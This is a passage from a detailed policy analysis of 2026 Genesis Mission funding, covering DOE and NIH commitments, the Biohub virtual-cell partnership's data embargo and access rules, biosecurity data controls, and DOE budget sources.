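The next month DOE invited applications for $293 million in funding. Phase I awards pay $500,000 to $750,000 over nine months, and Phase II awards pay $6 million to $15 million over three years, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces $293 Million in Funding to Support Genesis Mission* (2026). A Phase I team must show with measurements that AI improves a piece of research enough to justify a larger project. Of the 21 topics in the call, only the biotechnology one was mainly about biology. As Lockwood understands it, DOE took the $293 million out of its program offices' research budgets and made the offices compete to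 get it back, a practice that became controversial later in the year.

DOE announced 278 selections at a summit in Washington on July 22. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits 4. The largest award, $60 million for a nuclear energy project called Prometheus, went to a team led by Idaho National Laboratory, according to Nuclear News' *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* (2026). AIP's *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026) reported that Gil put DOE's spending on the research awards at over $250 million. Without Prometheus, that leaves about $190 million for the other 277, an average of roughly $690,000. This average is within the Phase I range, so most of the 278 are probably nine-month trials.

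In October the Department of Energy added the 12 larger awards, worth $159 million, and six small ones, for a first-year total of 297 projects. The July and October awards together exceed the $293 million in the call, so DOE presumably added money or will pay for part of the work from later budgets.

On the day of the summit the White House also announced "more than $5 billion in Federal commitments", which covers contributions from all the agencies. Skinner (2026) took this to mean that the 278 projects would share up to $5 billion, but that would average $18 million each, more than the largest Phase II award on offer. The White House does not seem to have published a breakdown, but several agencies gave their own figures.

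| Agency | Amount ($ million) | What the amount covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defense Department | More than 1,500 | 200 in fiscal 2026 and 1,300 in fiscal 2027 |
| NIH | More than 1,200 | Fiscal 2026 money already obligated and fiscal 2027 plans |
| National Science Foundation (NSF) | About 583 | Automated laboratories, data centers and an open call |
| DOE | More than 250 | Research awards |
| NASA | More than 100 | Its administrator's estimate for the next few years |

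These add up to about $3.6 billion. The rest may come from the other agencies, or from DOE spending that Gil didn't count as research awards.

The White House counted research awards, calls for proposals, "specialized scientific datasets, and research facilities" as agency commitments, whether or not they involved new money. Some of the $3.6 billion was already legally committed to particular grants and contracts, and some was only planned. Over a third of it, the Defense Department's $1.3 billion, was for fiscal year 2027, which hadn't started and which Congress hadn't funded. Kratsios told the House science committee that the money would come from existing agencies such as NSF and NASA. Biohub followed much the same practice in October, when it counted old NIH data and future DOE spending toward its $1.8 billion.

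Even the research awards were uncertain. DOE warned in July that "selection for award negotiations is not a commitment" to provide funding, and that it could withdraw a selection for any reason during negotiations.

### What BER chose

BER, the DOE biology program, chose 58 of the projects. These are a good guide to what BER funds under the Genesis Mission when it makes its own choices. The DOE Office of Science's *The Genesis Mission* (2026) lists 26 on predicting water supplies (including 13 on clouds), 11 on critical minerals, six on the underground movement of water and chemicals, one on the power grid, and one on fluid flow. The other 13 are listed under "Scaling the Biotechnology Revolution".

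Universities lead all 13, each with at least one national laboratory as a partner. Three are about proteins, mainly enzymes, and six are about engineering microbes or communities of microbes. Two are about plants, including one on sorghum that doesn't fall over. The last two aim to design synthetic genomes and synthetic cells. None of the titles mentions human cells or disease.

The protein projects fit the Biohub effort best. James Fraser of the University of California, San Francisco, leads one on how enzymes move, with SLAC and the protein design company Profluent Bio. Proteins bend and bind by the same physics in people and bacteria, so a better model of how they move could help predict how a drug binds to a human protein.

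The microbe projects fit less well. Victoria Orphan of Caltech leads one on communities of microbes that pass electrons to one another. Chemical Online's *Caltech Joins The Genesis Mission* (2026) says it aims to learn how microorganisms thrive in real-world settings. Huimin Zhao's team at the University of Illinois will build what Biomass Magazine's *Illinois-led team selected for DOE Genesis Mission award* calls the first foundation models specifically for metabolic engineering, the redesign of a cell's chemical reactions. Some of that work could carry over to human cells, which share many basic reactions with microbes. But bacteria have no nucleus and control their genes in simpler ways, so data on which genes a bacterium switches on would be of little use for modeling a liver cell.

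"Toward a U.S. Institute for Cell Design" is the project closest to a virtual cell. Roseanna Zia of the University of Missouri leads it, with partners that include NVIDIA and the J. Craig Venter Institute, which built a bacterium with fewer than 500 genes. A cell that small is a sensible place to start because researchers can hope to account for every gene. But it can't show how one set of 20,000 genes produces both liver cells and neurons, and current models are worst at predicting differences between cell types.

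Jennifer Brophy's project at Stanford may have the most useful method. It combines AI models with large-scale DNA synthesis to design how genes switch on in plants. Plant cells have nuclei and control their genes in some of the same ways as human cells. A human version would need new experiments, but the team might be able to reuse its way of choosing and testing DNA designs.

The 13 projects could therefore give Biohub some useful methods but little useful data. BER did not list amounts, but at the $690,000 average the projects would cost about $9 million, compared with the $100 million or so a year that DOE pledged in October. Even the RNA structure award that DOE announced the day after the Biohub deal is for engineering crops and microbes. To spend most of its pledge on human cells, DOE would have to fund a kind of biology that BER largely left out in July. It could start to do so with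 the larger awards, which Phase I winners can apply for until December 17, 2026.

### NIH joins

At the July summit the White House announced 18 challenges, four of them under the heading "Helping Americans Live Longer, Healthier Lives". Some of the 18, such as improving the power grid, repeated DOE's list from February. Others depended on medical data that DOE doesn't have.

The challenge that matters most for Biohub is "Predicting Living Systems", whose stated purpose is "to make biology as predictable as the physical sciences". The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), DOE, NSF, and the defense and agriculture departments are to combine their biological data with AI models and autonomous laboratories. The models should connect genes and proteins to the behavior of whole living systems. A virtual cell would be a large step toward that, and in October NIH said the joint effort with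 Biohub "aligns with" the challenge.

The White House set no target for it, whereas the grid challenge is supposed to make decisions 20 to 100 times faster and improve cost and reliability by at least 10 percent. An equivalent target for cells could be a minimum score on unseen cell types in a test like the Virtual Cell Challenge. Without such a target, it will be hard to tell whether the agencies have succeeded.

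The health department also put another goal, tackling chronic disease, ahead of predicting living systems. HHS (2026) titled its announcement "HHS Joins the Genesis Mission to End America's Chronic Disease Epidemic", and Fierce Biotech (2026) describes chronic disease as the flagship challenge.

NIH's part of the program is the Bio Genesis Mission. On the day of the summit, NIH director Jay Bhattacharya announced it in the agency's *Statement on the Launch of the Bio Genesis Mission* (2026). The mission covers six challenges: predicting living systems, biomanufacturing, detecting biological threats, childhood cancer, drug discovery, and the causes of chronic disease. Nicole Kleinstreuer spoke for the mission in the Biohub announcement.

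Bhattacharya's goal was to halve, within ten years, the time it takes for a discovery to reach patients. *Bio Genesis Mission*, NIH's web page for the program, gives the goal as doubling the pace of biomedical innovation in "five to 10 years". The two goals are nearly the same, but the second could have a deadline up to five years earlier. Either would be hard to check. An often-cited estimate is that discoveries take about 17 years to reach routine use. To show by 2036 that the delay had fallen to eight and a half years, NIH would need discoveries from around 2027 that had already reached patients. Bhattacharya acknowledged that people had promised faster discovery through AI before and that "skepticism is warranted".

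Bhattacharya also said that more than $1.2 billion of NIH's funding, partly "obligated" in fiscal 2026 and partly planned for fiscal 2027, was "aligned" with these challenges. He gave the figure 11 weeks before the Biohub announcement, it covers all six challenges, and his statement doesn't mention Biohub, so it isn't a pledge to Biohub. NIH hasn't published how much of the money is for predicting living systems. NIH is already legally bound to pay the obligated part, mostly to researchers with projects of their own. The planned part depends on Congress. The total is a little more than 1 percent of NIH's budget over the two years.

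The $1.2 billion, which is mostly for current and future research, is also separate from the $500 million of past spending in Biohub's release. The two figures could overlap slightly if, for example, NIH and Biohub both counted this year's spending on the same cell atlas. Neither organization has published enough detail to check.

Bhattacharya promised new Bio Genesis funding opportunities "soon". As of early December 2026, NIH does not seem to have published a call under that name for virtual cells or perturbation data. It has published calls on related subjects. In one, *Systems Biology of Infection and Inflammation in Chronic Diseases*, NIH asks researchers to combine patient records, large molecular datasets and AI to study how infections contribute to chronic disease. This call would suit the chronic disease challenge, but it seems to be an ordinary institute program and has no evident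 connection to Biohub.

### How the Biohub deal differs from other partnerships

In most Genesis partnerships, outside organizations add to a program that DOE runs. At the July summit, the Department of Energy (2026) announced more than $800 million in support from members of the Genesis Mission Consortium, which then included DOE's 17 national laboratories and 41 companies, nonprofits and philanthropies. The members offered computing, access to AI models, expertise and some cash. Google offered $40 million in AI usage and cloud credits. Companies also share the costs of individual projects. One team raised more than $200 million from industry and $30 million in private capital alongside its federal award, according to The Next Web's *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*. Foreign governments have joined too. GovConWire's *White House Commits Over $5B to Expand Genesis AI Mission*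 mentions a $1 billion partnership between DOE and Japan in June.

With Biohub, DOE is instead adding to an effort that a private organization started. It can draw on Biohub's experience with human cells rather than build that expertise from scratch, but it has less control over whether its data become part of something useful, since that depends on what Biohub and the others measure.

The closest federal comparison is NSF's awards for 20 "programmable cloud laboratories", where scientists elsewhere will be able to send instructions to robots over the internet. NSF is spending $400 million on them over four years, an average of $5 million a year per laboratory, in partnership with the Astera Institute, a private research organization in Berkeley. NSF has to divide the laboratories among many sciences, but if biologists get enough time on them, they could produce perturbation data sooner than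 DOE's microbe robots could.

NSF is also paying $83 million for six centers that will help scientists find and share data. It offered up to $100 million more for AI-ready datasets, with proposals due on November 4, 2026. This second program can pay for work like the curator's in the liver example, including using AI to write missing descriptions and combine datasets. NIH has promised to coordinate similar work with Biohub but has not committed a specific amount. NSF's money covers all of science and engineering, so cell biology may get little of it, but applicants know how much is available and whom to ask.

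The Defense Department keeps tighter control of its Digital Biosecurity Forge, a computing system it is developing with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Skinner reports that the project's funding is to grow from $30 million in 2026 to $150 million in 2027. The department is less likely to share the results widely because it funds the project and its partner is a government laboratory.

The arrangements also differ in where the data go. BER's July projects must add their data and models to the Genesis platform. Biohub's *Open data for predictive AI models of biology* (2026) describes a separate layer that Biohub is organizing for its partners' data, with shared standards, common identifiers and "a single point of access". DOE's cell data could end up in both. That would be easy if ModCon and Biohub used the same labels, but otherwise DOE's laboratories might have to describe every experiment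 twice. Neither ModCon nor Biohub seems to have published a plan for connecting the systems.

DOE and NSF choose most of their projects by inviting applications and having experts review them. The White House budget office has proposed a rule that would instead let political appointees choose which research gets funded. Thousands of scientists have objected, while Kratsios defends the rule as a way to support less conventional ideas. In the Biohub partnership, DOE and NIH probably decide what to contribute, and Biohub decides how to spend its own money. The partners have not announced a joint board or a procedure for choosing which cells to measure first. They may not need one while each works on its own part, but they will if they want to send the same cells from Biohub's laboratories to DOE's instruments.

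## October 2026: who may use the data, and when

Not everyone will get the same data at the same time from the collection Biohub is assembling, which it calls an "open resource". Companies that pay for data can keep it to themselves for a year, and NIH can release some human data only to researchers it approves. Alex Rives has said that the government-funded work will have no embargo, but DOE and NIH do not seem to have promised this themselves.

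### The companies' year

Biohub offers the year of exclusive access to attract private money. Rives called it an "embargo period" in KSL's Reuters story and told Axios, as Constantin reported, "We have to have some incentive for commercial players." 张 (2026) notes in *AI企业向生物学研究链条上游延伸*, a report for China's *Science and Technology Daily*, that release dates and conditions may therefore differ between datasets.

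Biohub does not appear to have published the embargo terms, so it is unclear when the year starts. If it starts on delivery, and the first data arrive in October 2027 as Rives expects, the public would get the companies' part of those data in October 2028. If it starts when a dataset is complete, a dataset that takes two years to build could stay private for three years. It is also unclear whether each company sees only the data it paid for.

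To roughly estimate the advantage of getting data a year early, suppose company-funded data arrive at a steady rate. After two years, the funders would have twice as much of these data as the public, and after five years, 25 percent more. Under the scaling law described earlier, with α between 0.05 and 0.3, the extra data would lower the reducible part of a model's error by 3 to 19 percent after two years and by 1 to 6 percent after five. The real gap would be smaller, because everyone can also train on data that aren't embargoed.

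The main benefit of early access may be patents rather than a better model. A drug company that finds a promising target during its year can seek patents on drugs against it before anyone else sees the data. Only large companies can easily afford early access, since the three current funders are contributing an average of $100 million each. Rives said that Biohub would approach pharmaceutical companies next, so embargoes could spread to more of the collection.

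The best defense of the embargo is that removing it would reduce the amount of data rather than make the data available sooner. Drug companies often keep their experiments private permanently, and a university laboratory would rather have the results in 2028 than never. This argument is convincing if the companies pay for measurements that nobody else would have funded, but less so if they pick the most valuable experiments, such as those on diseased human tissue, and leave the rest to public funding.

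Biologists have accepted delays like this before. The Protein Data Bank lets scientists hold back a structure for up to a year while they wait for a journal to publish their paper. In 1996, the leaders of the Human Genome Project instead agreed to post new sequence within 24 hours, partly to discourage patents on it. Biohub has been vaguer about timing in the past. When it joined Tahoe Therapeutics and the Arc Institute to measure more than 120 million perturbed cells, Priscilla Chan wrote only that the data would "eventually" be open, according to OncoDaily's *Biohub Partners with Tahoe Therapeutics and Arc Institute on Virtual Cell Models*.

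### One dataset with three sources

Rives's promise is easy to keep if company-funded and government-funded work stay separate. It is harder to keep if the partners measure the same cells, which is when DOE's instruments would be most useful.

Suppose a company pays Biohub to switch off 1,000 genes in liver cells, one gene per dish, and count the RNA. Biohub sends frozen extracts from the same dishes to EMSL, which measures the proteins at DOE's expense. A curator then standardizes both sets of results alongside an NIH atlas of healthy liver.

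| Part of the dataset | Who pays | Rules likely to apply | When the public gets it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RNA counts, and the list of which gene is off in each dish | The company | Its contract with Biohub | After the one-year embargo |
| Protein measurements | DOE | EMSL's user terms and DOE's public-access policy | By publication of a paper, or sooner if DOE chooses |
| Healthy-liver atlas | NIH, in the past | The donors' consent and the repository's terms | Already, unless access is controlled |
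| Merged training set | All three | Not published | Unknown |

Federal public-access policy is stricter than Biohub's embargo but has a gap. As acting head of the White House science office, Nelson (2022), in *Ensuring Free, Immediate, and Equitable Access to Federally Funded Research*, recommended that agencies make "publications and their supporting data" free without an embargo by the end of 2025. She mainly wanted to end the option to keep federally funded papers behind a paywall for 12 months, the same length as Biohub's embargo. She wrote that "financial means and privileged access must never be the pre-requisites" for benefiting from such research. The recommendation covers only federally funded work, and the quoted wording ties the data to a publication. If EMSL's scientists never write a paper on the liver proteins, or agree to wait a year before publishing, that wording sets no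 date for releasing the data.

NIH closes this gap for its own grants by requiring researchers to share their data when they publish or when the grant ends, whichever comes first. NIH's *Request for Information* (2026), an August notice about sharing results with patients, described the agency's data-sharing and public-access policies as current.

DOE's user facilities generally offer two kinds of agreement. Under a non-proprietary agreement, DOE charges nothing for standard use and expects users to publish their results. Under a proprietary agreement, users pay the full cost and can keep their results private. A company could therefore keep the liver protein data under embargo by paying EMSL's costs itself, but it shouldn't be able to if DOE pays, unless the partners agreed otherwise.

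If DOE and Biohub signed a cooperative research and development agreement, one of the options in the Genesis Mission order, federal law would let DOE withhold the resulting data for up to five years. Nothing suggests that DOE plans to do this, and Darío Gil spoke of "a new standard for open science". But the only reported document is a memorandum of understanding, which the partners have not released.

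Biohub does not seem to have announced a license for the initiative's data, which would determine what people can do with it. CELLxGENE uses a Creative Commons license that allows any use, including commercial use, as long as the user gives credit. But Rives's team released a small version of the protein model ESM3 in 2024 under a license that barred commercial use. The partners could call data "open" under either kind of license, but a biotechnology startup would find data nearly useless if the license barred commercial use.

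Even if DOE released its liver protein measurements immediately, they might be of little use. The file would show the protein levels in each dish, but the records of which gene was off in each dish and which dishes were untouched controls belong to the company's part of the work. Rives's statement would still be technically true, but outside scientists would have to wait for the embargo to end before they could train a model on DOE's measurements, while the company could start right away.

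The partners could avoid this by agreeing to lift the embargo on any sample measured at public expense, along with its labels and controls. But companies might then keep their samples away from DOE's instruments, which would leave the collection with fewer cells that have both RNA and protein measurements. A shorter embargo for shared samples might be a reasonable compromise.

### Consent, and users abroad

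The healthy-liver atlas involves different limits, which protect tissue donors. Some of the consent forms that donors sign allow research only on a particular disease or only by nonprofit organizations. Isomorphic Labs could not use data limited to nonprofits, even after paying for the experiments that a curator wants to combine with it.

To use controlled-access data, a researcher applies to NIH and describes the project, and federal employees review the request. If they approve it, the researcher agrees not to share the data with anyone outside the approved group and to destroy it when the project ends. In September 2025, NIH set common security standards for the repositories that hold such data (NIH, 2025), and the last of these standards took effect on February 25, 2026.

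In April 2025 NIH also barred institutions in "countries of concern" from its controlled-access data. The Justice Department rule behind the ban named China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. It limits transfers of DNA data on more than 100 Americans, and of data on RNA, proteins and similar molecules from more than 1,000. But the rule exempts data that anyone can lawfully download from an open repository, so a laboratory in Shenzhen can use CELLxGENE. Jin Xin, deputy head of the genomics company BGI's research institute there, told 张 that open, standardized data would let more institutions and companies develop drugs with AI.

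These rules complicate Biohub's plan for "a single point of access". NIH does not consider access controlled if a website only asks users to register. To provide the restricted files itself, Biohub would have to check users' identities, review each request in advance, exclude the listed countries and meet federal security standards. It would be simpler for Biohub to list the restricted datasets in its catalog and send people to NIH for the files.

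Linking datasets can also make it possible to identify people from records that are low-risk on their own, according to EBRC (2026), a US consortium for engineering biology. For example, one liver dataset might give a donor's age, hospital and rare disease, and another the same donor's RNA. Biohub's common identifiers would be valuable to modelers because they join such records, but someone would need to check the joined data for this risk.

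### When a model counts as data

The most important rule for anyone who wants to release a cell model openly comes from a short NIH notice, *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (March 2025). It classes a generative model trained on controlled-access genomic data, including the model's parameters, as a "data derivative". Approved researchers can train such a model if NIH has approved that use, but they can share it only with collaborators who also have approval. They must delete it when the project closes, though they can apply to renew the project.

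NIH is concerned that a model can memorize parts of its training data. Someone might then use clever queries to extract part of a donor's DNA sequence or confirm that a particular person was in the study. NIH calls the rule a temporary pause, and in 2025 it asked the public how researchers could share such models safely. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have issued replacement guidance.

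The rule applies however little controlled data a model is trained on. If Biohub trained a model on a billion openly available cells and 100,000 controlled ones, it could not post the model for download, even though the controlled cells would make up only 0.01 percent of the training set. Letting outsiders query the model through a website would probably count as sharing it too.

Biohub could train its models without the controlled data. Today, this would do little harm to a model of what happens when a gene is switched off, because most large perturbation datasets come from laboratory cell lines and are already open. It would do more harm to a model of how people differ, which needs each donor's DNA alongside the cell measurements, because DNA is the data NIH restricts most tightly. Biohub could also train two versions, release the one trained only on open data, and let approved researchers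 use the other in a secure enclave.

The same rule applies to recounting old RNA data, one of the repairs in the liver example. A published count table is often open while the raw fragments behind it are controlled. If a curator gets approval to download the fragments and recounts them, the new table is probably a data derivative as well, so the curator would also need NIH's written approval to publish it. A partnership with NIH could help a great deal here, since NIH could recount the fragments itself and decide which tables are safe to release.

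The rules may soon get tighter. In December 2025, NIH (2025) proposed a policy that would put most detailed molecular data from humans, including RNA and protein measurements, under controlled access by default. Researchers could share such data openly only if the donor had explicitly consented to open sharing and the institution judged the risk very low, or if a federal law or international agreement required or allowed it. Data shared before the policy takes effect could stay open, so the policy would mostly not affect the existing collections that NIH offered in October.

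New data could be restricted, because the draft covers data from human cell lines as well as from patients. Much of the best perturbation data comes from a leukemia cell line that scientists started around 1970, from a patient who could not have been asked about posting data online. If NIH paid for a new gene-switching experiment in that line, the draft would seem to put the results under controlled access. Biohub could fund the same experiment without NIH money and post the results freely. The restriction would do little for privacy, because the donor's DNA sequence has been public for years. It could also bring new models under the 2025 notice, depending on how NIH defines genomic data in future guidance.

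NIH seems aware that the draft may be too broad. It asked whether to set thresholds and said it might list low-risk data that researchers shouldn't have to control. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA, 2026) urged NIH to judge data by risk instead of type and to support AI development inside controlled environments. Comments closed on March 18, 2026, and NIH does not appear to have published a final policy. An exemption for established cell lines would remove most of the conflict with the Biohub effort.

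### Data about dangerous viruses

A separate debate concerns data that might help someone build a biological weapon. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose sorting biological data into five levels. The lowest covers the vast majority of data and has no restrictions. The other four cover certain data about viruses, with tighter controls on data that could contribute more to a pandemic. Approved scientists would run their software on a secure computer instead of downloading the most sensitive data. More than 100 researchers have endorsed a framework of this kind, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026).

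The case for controlling data rests partly on experience with existing models. When the developers of ESM3 left viral proteins out of its training data, the model did noticeably worse on tests about viruses. Some other developers have voluntarily made similar choices. But if the excluded data remain on the web, someone else can further train an open model on them. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that controlling a small amount of new data could therefore make it safer to release models openly.

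They also acknowledge a weakness in their levels, which are based on the assumption that a model needs data closely related to a dangerous ability to acquire it. Some models already predict certain properties of viruses from sequences alone, without the laboratory measurements that the stricter levels are meant to protect. If models get better at generalizing from ordinary data, the controls would prevent less but burden researchers as much as before.

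Others worry more about the harm restrictions could do. Rosetta Commons' *Debating the balance between model openness and biosecurity guardrails* (2026) reports concern that badly designed safeguards would most hurt scientists in poorer settings, who depend on open software to fight disease. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post sympathetic to the proposal, raises the concern that controls could slow the response to an outbreak. In January 2020 scientists posted the new coronavirus's genome openly, and vaccine developers started work within days. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. This exemption answers much of the objection, but in the first week of an outbreak it may not be clear whether it applies, and someone would have to decide quickly.

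Federal policy so far deals mainly with experiments and DNA orders, not training data. OSTP's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), approved on July 20, bars federal funding for research whose risks the government thinks clearly outweigh its benefits. It replaced a 2024 policy on research that people could misuse. OSTP will also convene a group of agencies to monitor AI in biology, but the policy doesn't ban the use of AI in hazardous projects outright, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). The administration may have trouble going further soon. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the White House had lost much of its specialist biosecurity staff and at times had nobody working solely on biosecurity.

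Almost none of the data in the Biohub effort would fall under the proposed restrictions. Data on healthy cells, cancer cell lines, and cells that have been treated with drugs or genetically altered would all be in the unrestricted level. So would DOE's data on bacteria, fungi and plants, because the four restricted levels concern viruses. The most likely exceptions are new experiments on human cells infected with a virus, which could matter for NIH's work on infection. Existing public data of that kind would mostly stay open, since Bloomfield and colleagues focus on newly created data.

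EBRC wants tiered access to all federal biological data, partly because combined datasets could reveal things about a pathogen that no single dataset does. Such a rule could cover a merged collection like Biohub's even if each dataset in it were harmless on its own. Someone would then have to review each addition, and the partners have not said who.

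## March to December 2026: where the Energy Department's $500 million could come from

DOE does not seem to have named the budget that will pay for its part of the Biohub effort. As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a full budget for even the first of the five years. DOE could still meet the pledge fairly easily, because $100 million a year is a small part of what the Office of Science spends, and much of the pledge could be machine time that DOE already pays for. New measurements of human cells would be harder to fund, since the money would probably have to come from other research.

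### From a pledge to a payment

DOE can't yet commit the whole $500 million because Congress usually funds agencies for one fiscal year at a time, starting on October 1. An agency "obligates" money when it signs a grant, contract or other agreement that legally binds it to pay. Officials who obligate money that Congress hasn't appropriated can face criminal penalties. In April, Gil acknowledged that Congress controls funding for the Genesis Mission (Liu 2026, *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*).

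If the five years are fiscal 2027 to 2031, the pledge depends on five appropriations from at least two Congresses, and the next president will propose the last two budgets.

Research teams can also lose money at later stages. DOE warned the teams it selected in July that it may drop projects during award negotiations, and it sometimes cancels signed grants. In 2025 it canceled more than 300 clean-energy grants. *Energy Secretary Takes Heat in First House Science Hearing* (Zhang, 2026) reports that a court ruled in April 2026 that DOE had unlawfully targeted recipients in Democratic-led states, but restored money only for the seven grants in the lawsuit. Wright denied that politics played a part. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, also found that DOE's reported 2025 budget had moved money from wind and solar power to water and geothermal energy. Cell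 biology is much less of a political target than wind power, so a similar cancellation seems unlikely under this administration. But DOE evidently treats its spending plans as easier to change than Congress intends.

### Six possible sources

The pledge averages $100 million a year, a little more than the Joint Genome Institute costs to run. As a share of the 2026 budgets for the Office of Science and BER, that is

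100 ÷ 8,400 ≈ 1.2 percent of the Office of Science, or 100 ÷ 854 ≈ 12 percent of BER.

DOE could draw on several sources at once.

| Possible source | Size | Would it add measurements of human cells? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New appropriations | Depends on Congress | Yes, if DOE chose to spend them that way |
| BER's existing budget | $854 million in 2026 | Yes, but other biology would lose money |
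| The computing program's existing budget | Roughly $1 billion a year | No, it would mostly provide computer time and models |
| The July 2025 tax and spending law | $150 million for civilian AI research | Probably not |
| The laboratories' discretionary funds | A few percent of each laboratory's budget | A little |
| Time on existing facilities | Depends on how DOE prices it | Only if someone else supplies the cells |

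IFP, a Washington think tank, found that most Genesis money comes from DOE's regular appropriations or from the laboratories' discretionary funds. Laboratory directors use the discretionary funds for their own scientists' ideas. A director could support a pilot project on human cells at EMSL, for instance, but has little reason to spend much of the money on a national program.

The 2025 law is an unlikely source. Zhang reported that Congress added $150 million for DOE's civilian AI work, mainly to clean and prepare scientific data. That purpose fits the Biohub effort well, but the money helped pay for DOE's first Genesis awards in December 2025, and the department had to obligate it by September 30, 2026, a week before the Biohub announcement. The law's other $115 million for AI went to DOE's nuclear weapons agency.

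DOE could most easily reach a large total by counting facility time. If it reserved a tenth of the Joint Genome Institute for the Biohub effort and valued that share at a tenth of the institute's $96 million annual running cost, the contribution would be $9.6 million a year, or $48 million over five years. If it also reserved a fifth of a supercomputing center that costs $200 million a year to run (a made-up figure), that would add $40 million a year, or $200 million over five years. Together these would cover $248 million, almost half of DOE's pledge, without additional money from Congress.

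Reserving the time would still take it from other scientists who would have used it. A plant biologist might wait longer for a genome, for example. This loss would not appear in any budget, and nobody outside DOE could easily tell how much the partnership had added.

DOE could get new money later. In September the Energy Sciences Coalition (2026), which represents universities, companies and laboratories that want more DOE research, asked the administration to request at least $10 billion for the Office of Science in fiscal 2028. Its proposal includes $600 million more for national missions, among them Genesis and biotechnology. The coalition also wants Congress to let DOE reuse up to $5 billion in unspent money from earlier years. Lobbying groups seldom get everything they ask for, but if Congress granted all of this, DOE could fund the Biohub work without cutting anything.

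The most likely outcome is that facility time and computing make up a large part of the $500 million, as Gil's emphasis in October on DOE's "assets" also suggested.

### The 2027 budget

Sources give two figures for the Office of Science's 2026 budget. The House Appropriations Committee Democrats put it at $8.4 billion, up $160 million from 2025. The Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* requests $7,138.8 million for the office and lists this as a cut of $1,101.2 million, which implies a 2026 budget of $8.24 billion. The $160 million difference is probably unspent money from the 2021 infrastructure law, since AIP reported that Congress used such money to supplement some programs. The higher figure better reflects what the office could spend in 2026, but part of it may not recur.

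For 2027, the White House requested a 13 percent cut to the Office of Science and a much deeper cut to BER. The House bill rejects most of both cuts. The BER figures below come from Hill Heat's *Overview of the Department of Energy’s Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026), and the House figure for the Office of Science comes from the House Appropriations Committee.

| | 2026 enacted | 2027 request | 2027 House bill |
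| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Office of Science ($ million) | 8,400 | 7,139 | 8,525 |
| BER ($ million) | 854 | 396 | 800 |
| $100 million as a share of the Office of Science | 1.2% | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| $100 million as a share of BER | 12% | 25% | 12.5% |

The proposed BER cut would fall mostly on climate and environmental research. It would end DOE's atmospheric research program and close a network of atmospheric measurement stations (Zhang, 2026, *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research*). The White House wanted BER to focus on biotechnology and AI-based modeling of the earth and energy systems. A smaller BER could therefore still contribute to the Biohub effort, but with $396 million and several large facilities to run, it would have little money to spare for a new kind of biology. Wright told Congress that the cut would move money to where it had the most impact.

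The White House requested $1.2 billion for a new Office of AI and Quantum, which would support the Genesis Mission and help pay for three supercomputers, including Equinox and Solstice. It made no separate request for Genesis. Cho reported in *Science* that when DOE created the office in November 2025, scientists feared it would take over parts of the Office of Science. The request would have funded the new office with unspent money for hydrogen projects, so the $1.2 billion would not have come directly from research grants. Still, the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy’s Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* shows that the Office of Science would have lost more than $1 billion, while total funding under Gil would have risen by $116 million, to $8.38 billion.

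Both chambers refused the $1.2 billion. House appropriators support the Genesis Mission but asked DOE for more detail on its costs and infrastructure needs, according to the American Geophysical Union (AGU, 2026). DOE could reasonably include a breakdown of the Biohub pledge in its answer.

The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its draft energy bill on November 12. Wilkinson (2026) reported in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* that the bill recommends a ceiling of about $467.8 million on Genesis-related work across three DOE offices. If DOE spent $100 million of that on the Biohub effort, 21 percent of the total would go to a single partnership, and the rest would have to cover the platform and everything from fusion to the power grid. DOE would have a strong incentive to count ordinary facility time toward the pledge instead, because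 running an X-ray source for its usual users isn't obviously Genesis work and so might not count against the ceiling.

DOE is operating under a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps spending at 2026 levels until midnight on December 11. Such laws usually bar agencies from starting new projects. DOE can keep its sequencers and supercomputers running and can probably let Biohub's partners use them, but it may have to wait for a full-year budget before opening a new program on human cells. Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* says that the spending amounts are unsettled, as are the rules meant to stop agencies from redirecting money. If Congress passes another stopgap, DOE might not be able to start anything new until several months after the pledge.

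### The "Genesis tax"

The dispute over whether Genesis takes money from other research began in March 2026. *DOE's AI Genesis Mission Shifts Funds From Traditional Grants* (Griffin, 2026) reported that on March 4 DOE announced it was moving nearly 10 percent of the Office of Science's $8.4 billion budget into Genesis grants. That percentage can't be right, because 10 percent would be $840 million and the Genesis call offered $293 million, or 3.5 percent.

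Griffin may have mistaken a share of research money for a share of the whole budget, much of which goes to running and building facilities. The Energy Sciences Coalition has described an extra $420 million for the office's research as a 16 percent increase. That implies a research budget of about

420 ÷ 0.16 ≈ $2,600 million,

and $293 million is 11 percent of it. For scientists who live on grants, then, "nearly 10 percent" may be about right.

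The most detailed report of damage concerns nuclear physics. Granted AI's *The DOE's AI Pivot Is Starving Traditional Research* reports that the program's money for grants fell by 18 percent, that a further 10 percent went to Genesis, and that about a third of researchers seeking to renew their grants got nothing. Granted AI sells grant-writing software to the people most worried about losing grants, so these figures need more confirmation than they seem to have had. If they are correct and DOE took the 10 percent from what was left, each $100 of grants became $82 and then about $74. Genesis would account for about $8 of the $26 loss, a little under a third, so most of the loss would have had another cause.

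The DOE Office of Science listed seven of its programs as taking part in the Genesis call, including nuclear physics, BER, computing, fusion and high energy physics. How much funding each one gave up does not appear to be public.

In June, Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former physicist at a DOE laboratory, told Wright at a House hearing that the mission imposed a "Genesis tax" on the department's other research. Wright answered that it took nothing away because every field could use the AI tools. This doesn't really answer the objection, because better software may well help a nuclear physicist but doesn't replace lost grant money that paid a graduate student.

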